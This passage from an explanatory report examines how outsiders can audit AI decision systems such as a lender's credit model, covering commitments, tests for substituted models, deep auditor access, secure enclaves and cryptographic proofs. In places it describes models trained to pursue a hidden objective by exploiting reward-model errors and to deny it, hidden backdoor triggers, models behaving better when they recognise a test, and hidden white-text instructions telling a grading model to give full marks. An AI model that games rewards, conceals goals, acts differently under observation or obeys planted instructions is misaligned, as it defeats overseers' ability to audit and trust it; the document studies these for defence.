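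A regulator would need the legal power to make the provider take part and answer the full set. It would also need to know which group each person belongs to, include enough members of small groups, and get the true answers to its check queries from somewhere other than the audit. The provider would not have to alter or reveal its model. A refused applicant or a campaign group could not impose any of this. Even a regulator could not stop a provider from answering all 2,000 cases with a fairer model than the one it uses on its customers. Only the check queries could expose this, because nothing else links the audit to real decisions.

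### Committing to a system in advance

The fingerprint in step 2 is a commitment, and a provider can make one for its whole system as well as for a table of answers. It puts the file and a long random number, r, through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters:

c = H(file, r)

The provider publishes c and keeps the file and r secret. In a later dispute, a court's expert receives the file and r and recalculates c. Changing a single weight would change c, and finding another file that produces the same c is practically impossible. The random number r stops outsiders from guessing what the file contains. Without it, anyone could discover a committed cut-off of 500 by hashing every number from 1 to 1,000 and looking for a match.

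If Nadia's lender had published a commitment before using each version of its system, it could not later show a judge a fairer-looking version and claim it was the one that refused her. The commitment has to cover everything that affects the result. For a language model, that includes the weights, the settings and the standing instructions, because rewriting one sentence of the instructions could change many decisions.

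A commitment does not prove that the committed system made the decision, since a lender could commit to one system and run another. The expert can test this with a replay, running the committed system on the facts recorded in Nadia's file and comparing the result with the one she received. Two matching refusals are weak evidence, because many different systems would refuse her. Matching the exact scores of several hundred applicants would be strong evidence. A zero-knowledge proof (which shows that a claim is true without revealing the secret behind it) or an attestation from a secure enclave can link the decision to the committed system more directly.

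In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, recommended commitments. They argued that disclosing source code is often unnecessary for showing that an automated process is fair, because commitments and proofs can show that a decider applied the same rule to everyone while keeping the rule secret. They also argued that disclosure is often not enough, because even experts often cannot tell from the code how a program will behave, and the disclosed code may not be the code that ran.

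The argument that code is insufficient is even stronger for a frontier model, whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights. The argument that code is unnecessary has limits, because proofs can settle a question that somebody has thought to ask, such as whether two applicants faced the same rule, but do not reveal unsuspected faults like the one that auditors found in the source code of the DNA program FST. And a rule can be unlawful even if the lender proves that it applied the rule to everybody.

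### Updates after the audit

Commitments would reveal that a lender had updated its model since an audit, but not whether the audit's findings still held. Lenders often have good reasons to update, such as a change in the economy, and a thorough audit can take several months. A regulator that banned all changes in the meantime would keep outdated models in use.

Earlier research proposed requiring an updated model to give the same answers as the old one on the audit cases. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that this leaves almost no room for a real update, because there are enough audit cases to determine nearly the whole model. They propose that the owner tell the auditor which class of models it might switch to. The auditor then estimates the gap between groups from a random sample of the current system's decisions and looks for models in that class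 with the same gap. A "weak" audit finds one such model, and a "strong" audit finds all of them.

Ajarra and Basu proved that both kinds of audit are possible for any finite class of models. Strong audits are impossible for classes with infinite VC dimension, and weak audits are impossible for at least some of these classes. Infinite VC dimension means that the models in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers on arbitrarily large sets of cases. A model from such a class could therefore agree with the old one on all 400 audited cases and treat everyone else differently.

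A regulator could therefore clear updates in advance for a lender choosing among 50 scoring formulas. But a provider that retrains a frontier model cannot realistically list every model that might result, so the regulator would do better to test again after each significant change.

Keeping the gap the same also does not protect individuals, because an updated model could refuse a woman whom the old one would have approved.

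### Another model under the same name

A bank that uses a language model often does so through an API, an interface that takes a text and the name of a model and returns an answer. The bank cannot see which model produced the answer, and the company running the API can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model.

Unofficial resellers seem to commonly serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints (access points, each advertised as a particular model) from three companies that resell access to well-known models without saying how they obtain it. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions correctly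 through the official interface but only about 37% through the resellers. These results provide little evidence about official interfaces or large cloud companies. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a fingerprint match supports but doesn't prove a claim about a model's identity, and that an endpoint that passes the test may later serve a different model.

Researchers have developed several statistical tests for such substitutions. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks whether two sets of answers to the same prompts differ by more than chance would explain. One set comes from the interface, and the other from the published weights or from the same interface at an earlier date. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. This does not prove that the companies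 had swapped the model, because compressing it to save money also changes its answers.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address a harder case, in which a company sends only some requests to a substitute model and honest companies use different settings. They measure how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. A different setting, such as a higher temperature (which makes answers more random), tends to make all the answers more surprising, while a substitute model produces some answers that stand out. The test therefore adjusts for the overall shift and counts the answers that remain very surprising. When the researchers recalibrated a version of Gao's test to allow for the same range of honest settings, it detected none of the cases in which a substitute wrote 10% of 200 short answers.

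Two other methods need only the first token (a word or part of a word) of each answer. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on how often a model begins its answers with each token. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that a token that used to appear about half the time now never appears or always does.

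| Test | Error rates | Can it test a model whose weights are secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 5% false alarms; typically detects 77% of changes with about 10 answers per prompt | Yes, by comparison with its own earlier answers |
| Mei and colleagues | At most 6.9% false alarms on 26 honest endpoints; with 200 requests and 10% diverted, detection ranged from 0% to 100% across 16 settings, with a median of 99% | No, the tester needs the claimed model's weights |
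| *One Token Is Enough* | 7.3% false alarms and 7.3% misses; 10.6% of each with only about 120 queries | Yes, by comparison with an earlier fingerprint |
| Chauvin and colleagues | A 90% chance of scoring a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one | Yes, by comparison with its own earlier answers |

Mei's test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, hosted by its developer and writing long answers. Because the host of one endpoint adds its own instructions to every request, the test also flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A lender's system nearly always has such instructions, so an auditor would have to know them before using the test.

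When substitution is rare, even a test with a low error rate can produce mostly false flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints have secretly switched models. A test that is wrong 7.3% of the time, for switched and unswitched endpoints alike, would flag about 46 of the switched endpoints and 69 of the others, so 60% of the flags would be mistaken. A flag is a good reason to demand the provider's records, but it would not be enough to prove a version error in court.

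Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case the host, Together AI, had announced in its public changelog that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. A business that kept using the old name would have been switched to the new model without changing anything itself, and the people it made decisions about would have had no reason to read the changelog.

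All these tests require sending chosen prompts and reading the answers, which Nadia cannot do through a loan application form. The tests that work on secret models also need a recording from before the change, so a test begun after a refusal cannot show which model was running that day. The lender, however, could send its provider a few fixed prompts every day and store the answers alongside its decisions. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that even hourly checks would cost about 50 cents a year for each of the inexpensive endpoints they monitored. If Nadia disputed her refusal six months later, these records could help show whether the model had changed since.

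## Structured access: what auditors learn beyond outputs

Stored answers can show that a model changed, but not what changed inside it or why its developers made it weigh one fact more heavily than another. To find that out, auditors need structured access, which lets approved outsiders see more of a system than ordinary users can. This access can expose faults in the training data and the provider's procedures that no number of queries would reveal. For small scoring models, however, recent experiments suggest that seeing the weights adds little if an auditor can already send unlimited queries.

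Casper and colleagues made the first full case for deeper access in 2024. At the time, as far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of the leading AI systems consisted mainly of querying them. Some companies wanted to keep it that way. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

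They argue that nobody can try every possible input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss unusual failures. A system can pass a statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. Queries also can't isolate which part of a system produced a decision. If Nadia's lender used a filter that rejected some applications before the model scored them, an outsider would struggle to tell the filter's rejections from the model's.

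Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to see the model's inner workings and what they call "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documents and the results of internal tests. The provider can let auditors run any analysis they like on the model while preventing them from copying the weights, for example in a secure enclave.

### What each kind of access adds

The smallest step beyond seeing decisions is seeing the scores behind them. In one fairness audit, raw scores cut the number of samples Pitsiorlas and colleagues needed by more than two-thirds. For a language model, the equivalent is the probability of each possible answer, which helps auditors find inconsistency. Suppose a lender's model answers in one word and gives "refuse" a probability of 52%. If the lender's software picks the answer at random according to these probabilities, two runs on the same file will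 disagree about half the time (2 × 0.52 × 0.48). An auditor who sees the probability learns this from one query, whereas ten reruns would give only a rough estimate. This method fails if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability then depends on that reasoning, which can vary between runs.

Fine-tuning means training a copy of the model a little further on new examples. Casper and colleagues recommend it for finding dormant harmful abilities. It might also help to find an unlawful factor in a model's decisions. For instance, a provider could have trained its model never to mention ethnicity when explaining a refusal. If a little fine-tuning brings such remarks back, the auditor has a reason to look more closely. But the altered copy has never made a decision about anyone, and the fine-tuning may have created the remarks instead of uncovering them. The auditor should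 therefore fine-tune a model known to be free of the problem in the same way and compare the two.

A gradient measures how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. For Nadia's lender, the gradient is 2 points for each extra thousand of income and 30 points for each extra year at the address. That formula is so short that an auditor could learn as much from three queries. In a network with thousands of inputs, one gradient calculation can replace thousands of queries, which makes it easier to find a stand-in for race or disability that nobody thought to test. But gradients describe only small changes around one file. If a lender deducted 50 points from everyone under 25, the gradient for age would be zero at 23 and at 27, and the auditor would miss the step between them. The auditor could miss a hidden rule about one former address for the same reason.

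Activations, the intermediate values a network computes, can show whether the network still encodes information that the lender removed from the file. Suppose the files no longer record ethnicity. An auditor who knows the ethnicity of some applicants can train a small program to predict it from their activations. If the program does much better than chance on other applicants, the network contains the information, perhaps derived from postcode and first language. The network may not use that information, so the auditor then alters the activations that carry it and checks whether the score changes. A change would be good evidence of an unlawful factor that Barach's two-query test could miss.

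Training data helps most with invalid predictions. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained a network to predict which simulated brain haemorrhage patients would die within a month, but they lowered the recorded risk for women farmers over 65. This imitates deaths that go unrecorded because families take patients home to die. The network learned to underestimate these women's risk so much that a 30% chance of death would appear as about 8%.

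An auditor can query the network and find that it gives older women farmers unusually low risks. But the auditor can't tell from queries alone whether these women really survive more often or the hospital failed to record their deaths. To find out, the auditor would have to look at how the records were made.

Documents and conversations with staff can help auditors find errors that may leave no trace in the model. A change log can reveal a version error, and instructions to reviewers and records of their work can reveal a procedural error. A validation study can show whether the developers checked that the score predicts what they say it does. Internal test results may show that the provider already knew its model did badly for one group. Staff can explain why they chose a particular target or ignored a warning, which matters when the complaint is that the standard itself is wrong. But they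 may misremember or protect their employer, so an auditor needs documents to confirm what they say.

### A hidden objective and two studies of clinical networks

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested how well auditors with different access could find a hidden fault in a language model. They trained the model to do whatever it predicted reward models (programs that score answers during training) would favour, even when this made its answers worse for users. They first trained it on text describing supposed errors in reward models, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model went on to exploit other errors that had appeared only in the text.

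Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, studied the activations and tested the model with unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send queries and did not find the objective.

This supports Casper and colleagues, but not strongly. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with only queries. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

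In February 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published AuditBench, a larger successor with 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. They gave an AI agent different tools for investigating the models. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only query the model, especially those that use a second model to write many varied prompts.

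Liu and Yang's haemorrhage study compared the two kinds of access more directly. Their networks had up to 20 inputs and between 105 and 38,401 weights. Most contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to describe what each network computed by either reading the weights without running code, running code with the weights, or running code that returned only the network's predictions.

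Without code, GPT-6 Astra became unreliable when the network reached 3,457 weights. When it failed, it wrote that it couldn't do the calculations it had planned, so it computed the gradient at one typical patient and used that to describe the whole network. The gradient was correct for that patient but a poor description of the network as a whole. With code, it found every planted relationship, and hiding the weights made no measurable difference. It also found the women farmers in all six attempts with code, three with the weights and three without.

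Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. A written protocol of four rules determined which requests should go to a physicist instead of automated planning. Some networks had learned to ignore a rule because it had never applied alone in their training data (a confound). Others followed an outdated threshold for the dose to the spinal cord (a drift). A few had a hidden trigger that made them ignore a rule only when one measurement fell within a narrow range.

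Claude read the weights of all these networks without running any code. In separate audits of some of them, it could not see the weights but could design and send up to 150 test requests in three batches.

| Study | What the auditor looked for | Access | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One hidden objective in a language model | Queries, weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams |
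| | | Queries only | 0 of 1 team |
| Liu and Yang | Planted relationships in networks of 3,457 weights | Weights, no code | 8 of 12 runs |
| | Planted relationships in networks of 353 to 38,401 weights | Weights and code | 27 of 27 runs |
| | Planted relationships in networks of 3,457 and 38,401 weights | Predictions and code | 12 of 12 runs |
| Nusrat and Nusrat | Confounds and drifts | Weights, no code | 15 of 15 networks |
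| | | At most 150 queries | 5 of 5 networks |
| | Hidden triggers | Weights, no code | 1 of 3 networks |
| | | At most 150 queries | 1 of 3 networks |

In Nusrat and Nusrat's study, an auditor with limited queries and one reading the weights each found every confound and drift it was tried on and one trigger in three. The queries took two to three minutes per network, while reading the weights often took much longer. These published results don't support Liu and Yang's claim that the auditor with limited queries did worse, though the one trigger it found is a borderline success because Claude described a range 4.5 times too wide.

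### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from the number of possible inputs. A network with 20 numerical inputs has 190 pairs. Testing each pair on a ten-by-ten grid of values takes 19,000 predictions, which a computer can make almost instantly. If the network responds smoothly, this is enough to map most of what it does. A language model accepts any text, which no grid can cover, so the auditor has to guess what to ask. Training data can help guide that guess.

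Rarer flaws are also harder to find. In the first four networks that Nusrat and Nusrat trained, the ignored rule caused errors in about 3.7% of random requests. An auditor who sent 150 random requests would have a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one of these errors. The hidden triggers could affect at most about 0.25% of random requests, so 150 requests would have at most about a 31% chance of including an affected one. Claude chose its requests rather than sending random ones, but it had no clue to the trigger.

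Reading the weights didn't solve this problem. The confounds and drifts were visible in single units of the network, because a network that ignores a rule has weak connections to that rule's inputs, but the triggers didn't show up so simply. Nusrat and Nusrat also cite theoretical work showing that no efficient inspection of the weights can find some hidden triggers, so passing an inspection can't show that a model has no hidden rules. For a very small network, a verification program can prove that every answer follows a written protocol, but the protocol has to be exact and the computation required grows quickly with the size of the network.

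Claude had trouble clearing even small networks that worked properly. Of five, it cleared two without being pressed for a verdict, tentatively cleared a third when pressed, wrongly reported a fault in the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. An auditor's failure to find faults in the weights is weak evidence of fairness, even if a provider offers it as proof.

Both clinical studies also gave the auditor a way to know the right answers. A lender's critics rarely have one, because no protocol states which loan applicants will repay. Nusrat and Nusrat's protocol stated the right answer for every request. They turned it into a program and compared its answers with those of 21 networks on about 400,000 requests each. The comparison separated every flawed network from every sound one in less than a second. Neither study, however, tested a model close to the size of a frontier model.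 Nusrat and Nusrat report that in earlier research GPT-6 Astra could not identify from the weights which of two copies of a small language model (270 million parameters) had been trained to agree with its user.

These results suggest that what to request from a court or regulator depends on the type of model. If the lender used a small scoring model to refuse Nadia, her expert would probably learn as much from unlimited queries as from the weights, and Liu and Yang point out that such an audit would not require the provider to disclose the model. The lender's trade secrecy argument would then be much weaker, though it would still be reasonable to require the expert to keep the findings confidential. If the lender used a language model, the training data and internal test results seem more useful than the weights, which few experts could interpret.

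### Who has deep access now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has some of the deepest access any outside auditor has had. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require certain redactions.

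METR's first large assessment with high access asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews with staff, and studied internal data on tests, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

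METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that information had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended on that information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

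These rights let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. METR saw a private version of the report on its models' risks that Anthropic published in August, along with other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider who could only query the models would have had little basis for that judgment.

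OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for good results).
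- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Depending on the assessment, auditors can see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the staff responsible. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that Apollo Research accepted. Under these terms, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

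The rule on staff interviews is stricter. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from loose remarks and rumours, but also gives the company some control over testimony that might embarrass it. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

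Many AI safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of what the company had promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangements don't meet that pledge, and thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. The practice is still new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that there are no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

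### Auditors for affected persons

None of these assessments would help Nadia. They examine dangerous capabilities, misalignment and the speed of AI research, and OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. At that stage no bank has written instructions for the model, chosen a cut-off or decided who reviews its refusals, so an auditor inside OpenAI could not see any of the things that might have gone wrong at the bank.

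The auditors also have no duty to people like her. She can't ask METR to investigate a refusal, and METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it. A company that admits auditors voluntarily can decide what they study, and it has little reason to invite questions that might lead to compensation claims.

Some of their findings could still matter to her. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, among the reasons checking only the finished model is not enough. If a language model that screens job applicants behaved better whenever it recognised a test, paired applications could make a biased system look fair. Auditors who can see the model's activations and training records have a better chance of noticing this than a campaign group that can only submit invented CVs.

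One reply to the objection is that a representative body, such as a consumer association, a trade union or an equality regulator, could receive the same access. The idea has some basis in European law, since Article 80 of the GDPR lets people have a nonprofit organisation bring complaints on their behalf. But that article gives the organisation no right to examine a model, so for now access would depend on the provider's consent.

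A dispute in Britain suggests that this consent may be hard to get. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report on its research and the report's redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the full report or the missing information, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that these concerns might be a reason not to publish the material but did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

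Byrne is right about the distinction, which also underlies the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets. His committee speaks for the public more directly than any consumer association, and Anthropic still refused to give it an existing report. But the committee wanted to know how fast the company's research is moving and why, which is some of the most valuable information an AI company has. A consumer association would usually want something much less sensitive, such as the results of tests for bias in hiring, so a company might be more willing to agree. A legal right of access would be more dependable than relying on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

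The body would also need to be able to use what it found. METR could publish conclusions without most of its best evidence because its readers trust its judgment. A regulator might open an investigation based on such conclusions, but a court could hardly reverse Nadia's refusal based on evidence that neither she nor the lender was allowed to examine. An agreement that gives a representative body access should therefore settle in advance how the body can present its evidence to a judge.

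Cost is a smaller obstacle than METR's example suggests. Its assessment took roughly 28 weeks of one person's full-time work, which few consumer groups could afford, but GPT-6 Astra usually examined each of Liu and Yang's networks with code in less than 15 minutes. To check an ordinary credit score, a representative body would mainly need the right to send many queries, the lender's past decisions, and records of which borrowers repaid. It would do better to ask the lender for these first and go to the provider only for training data and test results that the lender doesn't have.

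## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

An auditor who sends test questions to a provider reveals the test, and a provider that hands over its weights may lose control of them. A secure enclave lets both run a test together without seeing each other's material. It can also sign a record of a single decision, which would help the person affected more, but that use is still mostly at the design stage. Cryptographic proofs offer similar guarantees without special hardware, though so far mainly for small models.

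### How an enclave audit works

Besides hiding its memory and signing attestations, an enclave disables the debugging tools that could be used to watch or alter the program, according to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a provider and an auditor can build a test on these features:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it with software that both sides have agreed on. This gives that side no special power except the ability to switch the enclave off.
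2. The chip computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads and signs the fingerprints with a secret key that comes from numbers the manufacturer burned into it. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the agreed software.
3. The provider sends its encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor sends the encrypted test questions and the code that scores the answers.
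4. Each side reads and approves the other's code. Either may black out secret parts if the software confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

For a lender's model, the agreed result might be a single number, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates.

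The fingerprint in step 2 is of little use to outsiders unless they know which software it belongs to, so the design calls for public source code that anyone can rebuild to get exactly the same fingerprint.

### What both sides still have to trust

Neither side has to trust the other, but both have to trust the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD. Anyone who obtained the secret keys could forge an attestation, and the manufacturer does not publish the code for the chip's lowest-level software. Both sides also have to trust that the manufacturer is not colluding with the cloud company that runs the machine, and that the agreed software has no serious flaw. Researchers have defeated some enclaves by physically tampering with the machine, and Intel and AMD have replied that their protections are not meant to cover such attacks. A provider that hosts the enclave in its own building has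 the best opportunity to tamper with it, so a court should prefer a machine that neither side controls.

### Trials so far

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for these tests, held a rehearsal in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used five rows of a biology dataset and GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) therefore argues that routine scrutiny needs simpler procedures as well as better technology.

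*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in Amazon's enclaves. The enclaves had limited memory and no graphics processors (GPUs), which normally run language models, so the researchers compressed the model. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as on the GPU.

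Most of this slowdown came from doing without a GPU. The compressed model produced 2.04 tokens a second on the same number of ordinary processor cores without an enclave, so the enclave itself slowed it by only about 10%. The enclave also roughly doubled the cost, because it needed a larger machine. The compression matters more to anyone who relies on the result, because the compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one. An enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, but the copy may still decide some cases differently.

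Newer GPUs have their own enclaves. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that the GPUs run at 98% of normal performance when using them, though NVIDIA sells the chips and so has an interest in the result.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite tested on a single one of these GPUs in Google's cloud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls this the first such test of a company's secret, frontier-class model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the test with safety prompts that no model had processed before, supplied by MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*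 treats the use of real secrets as the milestone, because in 2024 neither side had any to protect. The technical report gives a slowdown of under 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, not from the trial.

The trial fell short of the design in ways that would matter in a dispute. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's proprietary code, because replacing it would have taken too much engineering work. Outsiders could not exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which seems reasonable for a trial between partners, but a claimant should not have to accept evidence that the opposing side has verified itself.

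Larger models need many connected GPUs, and Trask, Messing and colleagues name supporting them as their next step. Companies already run large models in protected hardware, though they do so to keep users' data private. Google says its Private AI Compute system serves its latest Gemini models this way, and Google Cloud hosts a similar system for Apple. Outside reviews of such systems can leave gaps. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system, but the review excluded the AMD-based enclave platform it runs on. Even so, speed and scale no longer look like the main obstacles to using enclaves for decisions about people.

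### Proving where one decision came from

All the audits above produced a result about a model in general. Nadia could learn from such a result that her lender's model had passed a test, but not that the lender had used this model to refuse her. To show that, somebody has to link her file, the model and the refusal.

In one step of Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, an enclave loads the audited model, answers a user's prompt, and signs a statement linking the model, prompt, answer and audit result. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a statement in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit. Their published measurements cover benchmark tests but not this prompt-answering step.

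Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designed something closer to what Nadia needs, for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. For each application, the enclave would sign a bundle containing:

- a fingerprint of the file the applicant submitted;
- a fingerprint of the cleaned text that the model received;
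- a fingerprint of the full input, including the agency's instructions and scoring rules;
- a measurement that identifies the model, the rules and the software;
- the model's scores and reasons;
- the time, from a trusted timestamping service.

The agency would commit to its approved model and rules by publishing their fingerprints in advance. An appeals body could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that the approved version had scored this file and that nobody had altered the output afterwards. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the list of approved fingerprints, because an agency that controls the list has a conflict of interest.

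The cleaning removes instructions that applicants may hide in their files, such as white text telling the model to give full marks. It could also remove material that should have counted, so the agency would record any suspicious content and how it was handled.

If Nadia's lender kept such bundles, she could compute the fingerprint of the facts the lender says it used and compare it with the signed one. A match would prove that the model had received the value 0 for her years at her address. The copy of her data she can demand under the GDPR comes with no such proof. She would still need her tenancy agreement to show that the 0 was wrong.

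A dishonest lender could get around this by scoring her file in the enclave for the record while using another system to decide, or by running the file several times and keeping the result it preferred. Repeated runs would be easy to spot if every refusal letter had to cite one signed bundle and every run in the enclave had to appear in a log that nobody can edit. Bicakci's design includes such a log, but no log in an enclave can record what the lender ran elsewhere.

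In Bicakci's scheme, a human panel makes the final decision, which the agency records separately. The bundle would prove what output the panel received from the model, but not why the panel refused. Bicakci has published a design but no prototype, so what it would take to run in practice is unknown.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, Nadia would not have to trust a chip manufacturer. The lender first commits to its model. To prove a claim such as "the committed model gives this file a score of 470", it then writes the claim as a long list of additions and multiplications and proves that secret weights matching the commitment satisfy all of them.

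Nadia's expert can check the proof without repeating the calculation. Many proof systems turn the whole list into an equation between two polynomials, which are identical if the claim is true. Two different polynomials of degree d are equal at no more than d points, so checking one random point will almost certainly reveal a false claim. With a degree of one million and a point chosen from 2¹²⁸ numbers, the chance of missing a false claim is less than one in 10³². Further steps keep the weights hidden.

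A proof of correct inference shows that the committed model produced a particular output from a particular input, which is what Nadia needs. A proof of fairness concerns the model as a whole. Researchers have built several of these:

- Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, certify the fairness of fully connected neural networks, a relatively simple type.
- *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) covers any classifier that produces a score, as long as a method exists for proving that model's individual outputs. The provider commits to the dataset used to measure fairness as well as to the model, so a provider that also chooses the dataset could pick a flattering one.
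- *FairZK* (2025) needs no particular dataset, because it measures fairness from the weights and summary information about the inputs. Its result may therefore differ from the gap in a lender's actual decisions.

*FairZK* generated a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, which should be fast enough for most credit-scoring models. The Llama model in Schnabl's trial was about 170 times larger. In April 2026 Bicakci judged that proofs still took too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters. If Nadia's lender used a small scoring model to refuse her, it could probably prove the result mathematically, but for a language model an enclave is more realistic.

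*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) also mentions earlier work on proofs about accuracy, privacy and explanations. Proofs about explanations could help with the Vienna court's worry in CK's case that a company might supply a false explanation. The company would have to show that it had derived the explanation from the committed model by the stated method.

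### Checking a few of the provider's evaluations

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs certify computations, but sometimes a person has to judge each output, which can cost far more than running the model. In September 2026, Couteau and colleagues published methods that shift most of this work to the provider without requiring the auditor to trust the provider.

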